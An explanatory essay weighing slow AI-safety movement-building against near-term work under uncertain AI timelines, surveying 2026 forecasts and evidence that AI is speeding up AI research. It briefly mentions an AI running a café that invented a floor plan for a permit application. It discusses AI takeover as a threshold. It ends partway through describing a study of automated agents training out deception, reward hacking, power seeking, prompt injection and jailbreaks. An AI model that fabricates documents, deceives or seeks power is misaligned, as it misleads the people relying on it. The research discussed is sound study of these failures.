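# AI timelines and the value of slow-paying movement-building compared with near-term work

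## The choice between slow and fast work, and the argument from short timelines

People who want the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence to go well can do work that produces results within a year or two, or they can build movements, research fields and organisations that take five or ten years to produce results. Which does more good depends heavily on when AI transforms the world, and nobody knows when that will be. The question comes up mostly in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, and in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Some people in these communities think slow projects will mature too late to matter, while others think the date is so uncertain that giving up on slow projects would be a serious mistake.

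A student with 500 hours to spare over an academic year could spend them running an AI safety group at her university. The organisers of one such group, Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, described their 2024–25 year in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*. Their introductory course drew over 160 applications and filled 16 cohorts of six to eight students, each meeting for ninety minutes a week. The organisers estimate that fewer than one in five of these students become engaged members. Still, over nine in ten of the group's current organisers and active members came in through the course.

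She could instead do research herself through SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which pairs aspiring researchers with experienced mentors for part-time remote projects. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. SPAR's spring 2026 round lasted three months, offered more than 130 projects and did not require research experience. Projects typically took 5 to 20 hours a week. At 20 hours a week, one project would take about 260 hours, so her 500 hours would roughly cover two, and she would finish something within the year. The group might do more good in the end if a few of its members become researchers who otherwise would not have, but that would take years.

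### Terms

*Transformative AI* means AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress, or by being able to take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend). The philosopher Toby Ord uses roughly this threshold in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026) because he expects serious disruption to any plan that comes to fruition after AI reaches it. *AI timelines* are a person's probabilities for when transformative AI might arrive. Short timelines are scenarios in which it arrives within about three years, medium timelines in about ten years, and long timelines in twenty years or more.

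Writers on the subject often have some other threshold in mind, which can be reached at a different date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from the same research group, has scenarios in which fully automated AI research and development arrives at the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. That could come some time before the world looks transformed.

A project's *payoff lag* is the time between starting it and getting most of its benefits. Its *deadline* is the date after which those benefits are largely lost. Deadlines vary by project. For training safety researchers, the deadline is when AI systems can do the research better than the trainees, while for a campaign to pass a law, it is when the decisions the law would have governed have already been made, which could come earlier or later.

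Since nobody knows when the deadline will arrive, its timing is a matter of probability. The *survival probability* at a given date is the probability that the deadline has not yet passed. The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that it arrives, given that it hasn't already. The *break-even multiplier* is how many times as valuable a slower project must be, if it pays off in time, to equal a faster one in expectation. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard rate is a constant 10% a year. The survival probability is then 0.9 after one year and 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, after five, so the break-even multiplier for a five-year project compared with a one-year project is 0.9 / 0.59, or about 1.5. *Leverage* is the good that a unit of effort does if a given timeline scenario turns out to be true. It is separate from the scenario's likelihood, so a person could think short timelines improbable and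 still find that her work would matter most if they were true.

### Two distinctions that people run together

*Direct work* is work on the problem itself, such as safety research or drafting policy. *Movement-building* increases the number, skill or influence of the people working on the problem. *Near-term work* is any work, direct or not, whose main benefits arrive within about two years. In the student's choice, the direct work is fast and the movement-building is slow. People in this debate tend to talk as if that were always the case, but many choices don't fit the pattern.

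| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Direct work | A three-month research project; a reply to a government consultation | A PhD; foundational research |
| Movement-building | A three-month retraining programme for experienced engineers | A group for first-year undergraduates; founding a research field |

The retraining programme counts as fast because of who attends it. An engineer who already knows how to run experiments could be doing useful safety work soon after it ends. If the same three months were spent on an eighteen-year-old, most of the benefit would be years away. The length of a programme is therefore a poor guide to how soon its benefits arrive.

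Short timelines are a reason to avoid slow work, and they count against movement-building only where it is slow. Advice to student organisers reflects this. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, by Josh Thorsteinson, advises organisers to favour graduate students and skilled researchers who could have a meaningful impact within two to three years, to run selective training, and to write good handover documents so that the group survives in case timelines are longer than they think. It does not tell organisers to shut their groups, though it advises those who already do impactful research not to give it up for more organising. Partly because of timelines, Georgia Tech's organisers similarly planned to spend less time teaching new undergraduates and more time assembling teams from the talent already at the university.

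Graduate students may not produce results sooner than undergraduates. One reader of Thorsteinson's post objected that people with little experience have often produced some of the best work in AI safety, and that undergraduates will often look more promising over a two-year window. Thorsteinson took this as good news, since undergraduates are easier to recruit. If the objection is right, some movement-building that looks slow will produce results sooner than organisers assume.

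Slow direct work gets less scrutiny than it should. Ord's list of projects that take years to pay off includes movement-building, but also foundational research, PhDs, and advancing within a large organisation or government. Anyone who tells a student to skip a campus group because time is short should, for the same reason, have doubts about her PhD.

However, a single payoff lag doesn't capture benefits that may arrive throughout a project's life. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, made this point in the forum post *Enough about AI timelines* and the discussion under it (Elmore 2025). People who came to her for career advice had ruled out a PhD as if they could have no impact until they held the degree. But a doctoral student has some authority, usually some income, a flexible schedule, and a campus full of students to organise, which is how Elmore herself built effective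 altruism at Harvard. Her protests also draw attention while they are still small. If the deadline comes early, projects like these lose some of their value but not all of it.

### The argument from short timelines, and its rival

The case for putting near-term work first has five premises:

1. Transformative AI may arrive within a few years.
2. Little that matures after it arrives will count.
3. Movement-building takes years to mature.
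4. Effort counts for unusually much if AI comes soon.
5. If there turns out to be time after all, people can take up the slow work then.

Therefore near-term work should come first.

Thorsteinson argued that once AI can do 99% of the jobs that people now do fully remotely, human safety researchers will be largely obsolete, because AI systems will be doing the alignment research (if humans still control them). He concluded that "fieldbuilding is on a deadline". An organiser at the University of Chicago, commenting on *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, guessed that a very junior student needs three years or more to reach an organisation that does good research, even with help from a well-run group, which the organiser thought saves about a year. This is one person's estimate, and the organiser acknowledged a bias from thinking short timelines much less likely than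 most organisers do.

If all of that is correct, it justifies only a discount on the value of slow work. A slow project with a 30% chance of maturing too late keeps 70% of its expected value, so it still beats a sure near-term project worth half as much. Putting fast work first makes sense only if the chance of being late is very high relative to the extra return on slow work, or if something else favours the near term.

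The claims about leverage and postponement are supposed to tip the choice toward acting on short timelines. The usual argument for the leverage claim, which Forethought set out and then disputed, is that if AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each one counts for more, and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. On postponement, Oscar Delaney observed in *What timelines to act on* (2026) that someone who has prepared for short timelines can switch to long ones as evidence comes in, whereas someone who wrongly prepared for long timelines has no time to switch.

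If both claims hold, the argument is strong even for someone who thinks short timelines are fairly unlikely. They work on the scenario where their effort matters most, and lose little if it doesn't happen. But the claim about postponement is weakest for community-building, the work the argument would delay. Delaney added that community-building takes steps that must happen in sequence and cannot be rushed at the end. If a movement needs ten years to grow, a three-year delay in starting it makes it ready three years later.

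The opposing argument starts from the same uncertainty but supports slow work. Ord thinks that well-informed people disagree too much about the date for anyone to hold a narrow range of years, and that most forecasters, including those famous for short timelines, have wide distributions once they write them down. He calls this attitude "broad timelines". On a broad distribution, much slow work finishes in time. By his odds, a book that needs five years to have its effect loses only about a fifth of its expected value. Slow projects can also achieve several times as much as fast ones, because some of them compound, as when members recruit more members or a new field trains its own next generation. Such projects can therefore be worth more than fast ones even after a modest discount for the risk of finishing too late.

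Ord also concedes that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which makes direct work today worth more. He says this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains their best option about half the time after accounting for timelines. By this estimate, timelines often change which option is best, but not often enough to justify a general rule of putting near-term work first.

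Both camps use expected-value reasoning, and neither denies that AI could come soon. They disagree about how likely AI is to arrive early, how much larger the returns from slow work are, how much more an hour of work is worth if time is short, and how much is lost by waiting.

### How the debate developed

The worry that urgency could go too far dates back to at least 2022. That July, the LessWrong Curated Podcast (2022) carried Anna Salamon's essay *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, prompted by people who had told her they were putting parts of ordinary life on hold because AI risk was an emergency. Her first principle was that the right response depends on the emergency's time-scale. Short emergencies call for "borrowing from the future", whereas a longer one rewards investing in friendships, courage, and research that might yield a fresh insight instead of a predictable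 result. Salamon was writing about how individuals live, but the same reasoning applies to a movement that stops training its newcomers.

In November of that year, forum readers were discussing a proposal to delay the arrival of dangerous AI. *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* suggested that about 70% of community-builders carry on with typical community-building and 30% work on the delay. One commenter was struck that a one-year delay would give every alignment researcher an extra year. It would also give every slow project an extra year, so the choice between slow and fast work depends partly on whether anyone succeeds in delaying dangerous AI.

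By early 2025 the mood had shifted towards haste. LintzA (2025), in *The Game Board has been Flipped*, argued that recent developments, including shortening timelines and the new Trump presidency, had together made many existing AI governance strategies obsolete, and saw a good chance that "crunch time" had begun. Elmore's complaint that April was partly about this mood. She had watched people abandon projects that might peak in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse. She asked why, if the faster project were any good, they weren't already doing it. They were treating the median date as a cut-off and ignoring the half of the probability that lay beyond it.

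Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, replied to Elmore the next day. He thought timelines had shortened significantly between 2022 and 2024, and that many people in effective altruism should reconsider their plans as a result. For example, he thought general effective altruism movement-building had become less attractive relative to direct AI work. His claim was only about a change in relative appeal, and it concerned building a movement with many causes, not recruiting for AI safety in particular. In the same comment he backed paths that build influence into the 2030s, arguing that a large enough gain in leverage can offset the risk of being too late.

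The commenter tlevin agreed with Elmore that people plan too much around a median year, but thought she was wrong to say that better timeline estimates would change few decisions. Whom to lobby depends on whether the key choices will be made under the current US administration, and whether graduate school is worth the time "out of the action" depends on whether they will be made within a few years. Elmore prefers choosing a project that works on any timeline, and believes a pause on frontier AI development is one. This approach is attractive when such a project exists, but the student with 500 hours has no obvious equivalent.

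Forethought and Ord made a fuller case for slow work in 2026. In a January note, Forethought disputed the assumption that short timelines always have the higher leverage, but granted that outreach to high-school and college students seems much less valuable if AI research is fully automatic by the end of 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. In a March essay, Ord suspected that the people already working on AI risk had gone past hedging against an early arrival of AI and might be betting on one, though he admitted he could not be sure, since nobody has a full picture of what they all work on. Delaney accepted the broad timelines but found the reasons for acting on shorter ones "a bit stronger". He suggested focusing on the 30th percentile, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived.

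## When transformative AI might arrive

The first premise of the argument for near-term work is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Even forecasters who expect it to take well over a decade accept this possibility. Forecasters disagree about how likely an early arrival is and how much probability remains for the years in which slow projects would produce results.

### Why a plan needs more than one date

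Ord compared planning around uncertain AI timelines to planning for a town beside a volcano, in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Some experts expect an eruption within a year, others in ten years or more. If the volcano erupts within a year, the town won't have time to build earthworks to divert the lava and will need an evacuation plan. If the eruption is ten years away, earthworks could save the town. A mayor who adopts one expert's date prepares for only one of these outcomes. To divide her budget sensibly, she needs to know roughly how likely each is.

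A probability distribution for the arrival of transformative AI spreads 100% of the probability over the possible dates. Forecasters usually summarise it with a few numbers. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the year by which arrival is as likely as not. The 80% interval runs from the date by which arrival has a 10% chance to the date by which it has a 90% chance, leaving a one-in-five chance that the true date lies outside it. In a symmetrical distribution, the mode and the median are the same. Forecasts of transformative AI are lopsided, because it cannot arrive before today but could take fifty years, and this long right tail makes the median later than the mode.

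Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for short timelines, has published a probability distribution for when AI will match or beat the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. Ord used it as an example in his March essay for Forethought. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. Anyone who planned only for the most likely term would have ignored almost two thirds of the probability. Kokotajlo now expects earlier dates, but the case for planning across a wide range of dates still holds.

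Many people have already mistaken a forecast's most likely year (its mode) for its median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027, and many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction. That November they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Ord worries that if a widely publicised year passes without the predicted events, people will dismiss the whole community that talked about it. That would set back anyone trying to build a movement.

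### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord's distribution, which is for transformative AI, has the same shape as Kokotajlo's but is wider. His median is 2038, his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, and he gives about a 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years.

Ord's main argument for a broad range is that the experts disagree. Someone who holds a narrow range has to think it very unlikely that those who disagree see the matter more clearly, but Ord says that between equals this happens half the time. The experts' own distributions are also broad. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra (now at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, forecast when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal, and Ord thinks it would be reasonable to mix the three.

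By July his median was still 2038, and he told Wiblin that the best short summary of when AI will arrive was "We don't know". He couldn't rule out that it would arrive within nine months, or even that it already had in secret, though he thought that unlikely. He also thought AI that improves itself probably wouldn't set off an explosion in capabilities. He believed much depends on whether progress comes from many small tweaks, which current models may manage, or from rare creative ideas, which they have not yet shown they can produce.

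Ord argued that even a superintelligent system might not transform the world at once. He compared it to the brightest graduate in history, who could get an entry-level job anywhere but could not yet run Apple. The system might need another six months to 20 years to reach senior-level performance, depending on the job. If he is right, AI could automate AI research well before it doubles the pace of progress in the wider world.

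The argument from disagreement depends on the experts being roughly equally reliable and forecasting the same event. If they are forecasting different events, or if some have much better track records than others, a narrower range might be reasonable.

### What each forecast dates

People use the word "timelines" for different things. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) listed six in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including the date when humans drop out of AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and the date when everyone is dead.

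The earliest events in the table below concern AI research. Backlist's *Jack Clark's case for AI automating AI research by 2028* (2026) quotes the definition used by Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research set out his forecasts in the group's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, revised its forecasts on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

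The other forecasts are for broader capabilities. Metaculus is a website that pools forecasts from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with excellent records of forecasting world events. Erdil's latest figures are from *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026.

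| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | When made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, in Backlist | A model can "autonomously train a successor version of itself" | 60% by end of 2028 | May 2026 |
| Redwood Research (Greenblatt) | Full automation of AI research: firing all the humans would slow it by only about 5% | About 26% by end of 2028 | March 2026 |
| Redwood Research (Greenblatt) | Parity in AI research: a company would do better to fire its human researchers than to go back to 2020-era AI | 30% by end of 2028; median early 2031 | March 2026 |
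| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best humans without AI | Likely during 2027 | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | July 2026 |
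| Erdil, in Patel | Full automation | Median 2040 | November 2026 |
| Ord, in Wiblin | AI that could take over the world and doubles the rate of progress | Median 2038 | July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

Some of these forecasts depend on conditions that make arrival look earlier. The institute's experts gave a median 80% chance that the event happens before 2100, and their median date of 2050 assumes that it does. This implies roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of arrival by 2050, and an unconditional median later than that. Among the short forecasts, Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Greenblatt says his figures mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI. Anyone who thinks a slowdown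 has a fair chance of happening has reason to plan for later dates than either forecast gives.

The gap between the median dates for two milestones can also overstate the likely wait between them. Greenblatt's median for AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive work is about 3.5 years after his median for research parity, but he thinks the wait would probably be only about 1.75 years if parity comes before 2035. These estimates are consistent because each stage has some chance of taking a very long time, which makes the median for the total later than the sum of the medians for the stages. If parity arrives before 2035, people may have about half as long to prepare for the next milestone as the gap between his medians suggests.

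### Does the disagreement shrink when the definitions match?

Greenblatt gave automated research a 26% or 30% chance, depending on the definition, while Clark put 60% on a similar event by the same date. The gap shrinks somewhat if Clark's event is easier, which it may be, since a model could train its own successor and still do it worse than a human team would. But Greenblatt's two estimates differ by only four percentage points, so a small difference in wording can't plausibly account for a probability twice as high.

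The Forecasting Research Institute's event is a better test of whether definitions explain the gap between forecasts, because it is not obviously harder than Kokotajlo's. Beating a 90th-percentile professional is a lower bar than matching the top experts, but the institute's version must hold in every non-physical occupation, and most of the panel must agree that it has happened. The institute's experts still had a median of 2050, or later without the condition, when Kokotajlo's was 2030. The two events are so similar that their definitions cannot explain most of this twenty-year gap.

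When Kokotajlo and Erdil debated in November, Patel found that they agreed on more than he had expected. They disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, which Erdil put at about 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

Comparing medians can make two people look further apart than they are. If one gives an event slightly more than even odds before 2029 and the other gives it 20%, the first person's median is before 2029, while the second's could be ten or twenty years later, depending on how he spreads the remaining 80%. For someone deciding whether to start a three-year project, the relevant disagreement is between 20% and 50%, and weighting the two views equally gives about 35% or more. Ord's distribution implies about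 a 10% chance by early 2029, since his 80% interval began three years out.

None of these probabilities is small enough to ignore, so the first premise holds. But "may arrive within a few years" can mean anything from a 10% chance to better than even odds, and at the low end the argument needs much stronger support from its other premises.

### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 depend on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and that research produces better AI. During 2026, people argued over whether the loop had begun.

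In September Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Its own models did the rating, and humans still supervised the work. That same month the technologist and author Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, judged that the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks were flat. These claims could both be right, because Anthropic measured how much of the work AI leads, while Naam looked at how well another company's models perform. A company can give AI more of its work without getting better results on each task.

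Wiblin had already given reasons to be cautious about Anthropic's figures in July, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos would have suggested a better research direction than its staff 64% of the time, but it had picked cases where the researchers thought they had gone wrong. The figure was 20% where they thought they had chosen well, and AI did the judging. He also noted that Anthropic's index of overall capability jumped when Mythos arrived, then went back to its old pace for two months even though staff were using Mythos in their research. Mythos was much bigger than its predecessors, which might explain the jump by itself. Wiblin said it would be a big deal if the next release showed progress speeding up again.

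By November there was evidence that progress at Anthropic had sped up. METR's staff worked inside the company from August to October, with access to internal data and results from unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which meant about two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Humans still ran the research and used AI mostly as an assistant. The unreleased models affected the estimate. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still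 claim that there had been one jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

The estimate is still shaky. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported several of its other caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real gain, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which staff said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Its estimate was only 1.4 when it included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

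Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported his argument that the redacted details might help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but the public must still rely on METR's judgement about data from a single company. Google DeepMind reported no comparable milestone. Its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, released this autumn, listed its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. FutureSearch estimated a chance of about 31% that Google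 DeepMind will report crossing one before the end of 2027.

A one-off doubling in the speed of AI progress would bring transformative AI closer but wouldn't by itself make it imminent. The 2027 forecasts depend on the acceleration compounding. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if it does, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress by 1.7 times. Simple trend lines from there mostly gave a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they required it to match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, and a later date when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. They had no firm explanation for why the original model had failed to anticipate the acceleration, which is a reason to be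 cautious about the repaired version.

Wiblin gave the main reasons to expect the loop to stall. If AI researchers become abundant, progress will be limited by the chips needed to run experiments. Research problems also get harder as a field advances. Anthropic's research staff grew from tens to thousands over the last few years without radically speeding up its progress. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it said it had no confidence in that conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. AI is very likely contributing something to the pace of research at Anthropic now, but how far the acceleration will compound is an open question, and most of the probability of a 2027 arrival depends on the answer.

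### Should better forecasters count for more?

Ord treats the experts as equals, which looks too generous to those with the latest dates. The Forecasting Research Institute has itself said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Its superforecasters had proved their skill on other subjects, yet their conditional median was 2047, only three years earlier than the experts'. People who follow AI closely have anticipated the last few years better, so it makes sense to give their forecasts for the next few more weight.

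Giving specialists extra weight doesn't make the forecast much more precise, because they have been wrong in both directions. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt roughly halved the probability he had given at the start of that year to full automation of AI research within three years. By March 2026 he had almost doubled his estimate for full automation by the end of 2028, from about 15%, because AI had done better than he expected on huge software projects that are easy to check, where it can write its own tests and correct its mistakes until the tests pass. He called his estimates unstable, as he had changed them moderately in the previous week. He also expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, as Mowshowitz pointed out after METR gave a much higher estimate.

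The AI Futures Project has a similar record. In August it graded the predictions in *AI 2027* and judged that reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. That is impressive for a detailed story written sixteen months earlier, though the project was grading its own work. It had been wrong about China, where it saw no sign of the national consolidation of AI projects it had described, and about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. Less than three months later, METR's estimate surprised the project too. Even the most aggressive version of its model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November.

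In March 2025, Anthropic officially forecast that AI matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examined this forecast, and Greenblatt was sceptical of it. Humans were still running the research at Anthropic in October 2026, which leaves only a few months for the forecast to come true. In February 2026, Benjamin Todd told his colleague Zershaaneh Qureshi that the forecasters whose records most impressed him were giving about a 10% chance that AI would begin to automate AI research during 2026.

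A forecaster's good record of predicting AI benchmark results and coding progress is evidence that their forecast of when AI will automate coding is reliable. It is much weaker evidence about the chance that transformative AI arrives much later, because nobody has a record of predicting the arrival of transformative AI, and the specialists with the best near-term records still disagree about what will happen after coding is automated.

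### Did the evidence of 2026 narrow the range?

The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should, on average, shrink its uncertainty, but that the uncertainty could easily grow. If AI seems to be arriving sooner, forecasters can be a little more confident, but if it seems delayed, they spread their probability over many more years.

The range of forecasts from the project's own team has narrowed, but only after swings wide enough that a student choosing projects by them would have changed course more than once in a single academic year. In January, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, citing The Guardian, reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had pushed fully autonomous coding back from 2027 to the early 2030s and put superintelligence in 2034. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved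 his own median for AI that replaces a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November everyone on the team thought one would probably arrive in 2027.

Others moved less. In July, Wiblin thought the year's evidence had shortened his timelines by about a year, and that this was typical of people who follow the subject closely. Ord's median did not change between March and July, though he has not published a new one since METR's report. In November, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worried that some people were beginning to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He thought a plan was bad if it needed more time than 2027 allows or had no fallback in case things take longer.

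The November updates also provide less evidence than they seem to, because the several forecasters who shortened their timelines within days of one another were reacting to the same report. Lifland and colleagues called it the biggest single influence on their change of mind. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, the same error affects all of these forecasts.

Wiblin had listed four unknowns that kept arrival in the mid-2030s or later possible. One was whether automating AI research would make much difference if chips are scarce, and METR's findings weaken that doubt a little. The other three have hardly changed. Nobody knows how wide a range of skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people, or whether current models lack some crucial ability such as original insight, and it is unclear how far training on tasks with checkable answers carries over to messier work. METR's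 index measures performance on tasks with checkable answers, so a faster rise in its scores does little to answer that last question.

The models looked weakest at messy work. Wiblin described how Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and got through the Swedish paperwork, but it invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook. After two months, the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. Newer models may do better, but as of July, Wiblin knew of no test that could show whether AI's ability at this kind of work was catching up with its coding ability or falling further behind.

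If transformative AI does not arrive by about 2030, progress may slow. The AI industry has grown partly by taking chips and memory away from phones, games and other uses. Wiblin expects it to absorb a huge fraction of world production by then, after which it can't expand as quickly. A forecaster can therefore be more worried about transformative AI arriving in 2027 than she was a year ago and still assign considerable probability to the late 2030s.

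## What stops paying off when transformative AI arrives

The second premise of the argument for near-term work is that a slow project will count for little if transformative AI arrives before it matures. Ord, writing for Forethought, made the weaker claim that plans reaching fruition afterwards are "likely to be significantly disrupted". A disrupted plan can still do some good, and how much depends on what the project produces and which deadline it has missed.

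### Three deadlines

AI systems may become better at safety research than the people a project has trained. Companies and governments may make the decisive choices about advanced AI, such as what safeguards it needs and whether to slow down, before the project's recruits have any say. Control over all later choices may also pass to a few people or to AI systems. These events could happen years apart, and each destroys the value of different things.

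| What movement-building produces | Once AI does safety research better than people | Once the decisive choices lie in the past | Once a few people or AI systems have control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained safety researchers | Lose most of their value, though some could check AI's work | Keep much of it, since safeguards still need research | Lose nearly all of it |
| Officials who understand AI | Keep their value and may gain | Too late to shape the choices, but can enforce and revise them | Lose nearly all of it, unless the new rulers want their advice |
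| Voters who care about AI risk | Keep their value | Can still press for revisions | Lose nearly all of it |
| Public norms about AI | Keep their value | Keep some, by affecting how companies behave within the rules | Matter only if whoever is in control shares them |

A campus group might lead one member to become a safety researcher and another to become a civil servant, both ready to start work in 2031. If AI overtakes human researchers in 2030, the researcher loses most of the work she trained for, but the civil servant may have more to do, because the government will need people who can judge what the automated researchers produce. If parliament passes its main AI law in 2029, the civil servant arrives too late to draft it but in time to enforce it. Releasing a dangerous model is harder to reverse than passing a licensing law, because nobody can recall the model once thousands of people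 have downloaded it.

Companies could make the decisive choices well before AI replaces researchers. In May 2026 METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report, partly because its argument left out the possibility that AI substantially speeds up AI research before fully automating it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in *When AI Builds AI* that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Outsiders may not notice the acceleration when it happens, so campaigners could keep preparing for a choice that a company has already made in private.

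### The claim that safety researchers will become obsolete

Thorsteinson (2025) states the second premise most bluntly, claiming that human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do nearly all remote work. Safety research is mostly reading, coding, running experiments and writing, all of which people can do remotely, so AI could probably do it by then.

Thorsteinson was writing about technical researchers, and he did not think recruiting for other roles would stop being useful at the same time. He advised steering technically skilled students towards governance if they could not contribute to technical safety within three years. He also wanted groups to survive because they might be useful for advocacy later, and because emotional support for frightened students could become their most important function.

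Even for technical researchers, there may be a stage when AI does most of the research but people still need to check it. Anthropic has reached something like this stage with its code. The Decoder reported that human code review had become the company's new bottleneck, an instance of Amdahl's law, which says that when one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts limit the whole. If checking used to take a tenth of the time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the work gets only ten times faster. A good reviewer is worth more at this stage than before it, until AI can do the checking reliably too.

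### An experiment with automated safety researchers

An experiment from August 2026 gives some direct evidence about how close AI is to replacing safety researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could find ways to train bad behaviour out of other AI models. They later retitled the study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a narrower claim that fits the results better.

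They chose ten failures that researchers already know how to measure:

- sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief)
- deception
- hallucination (making claims that a given source doesn't support)
- concealing uncertainty
- reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants)
- power seeking
- social bias
- privacy violations
- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data the model is processing)
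- jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request because of how the user has disguised it)

For each failure, four AI agents surveyed the literature, and then five more worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings and code. The rules barred them from copying a stronger model's behaviour or using the test questions, and the scoring program disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

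Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, and its overall score was the geometric mean of those shares. Anthropic reported that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

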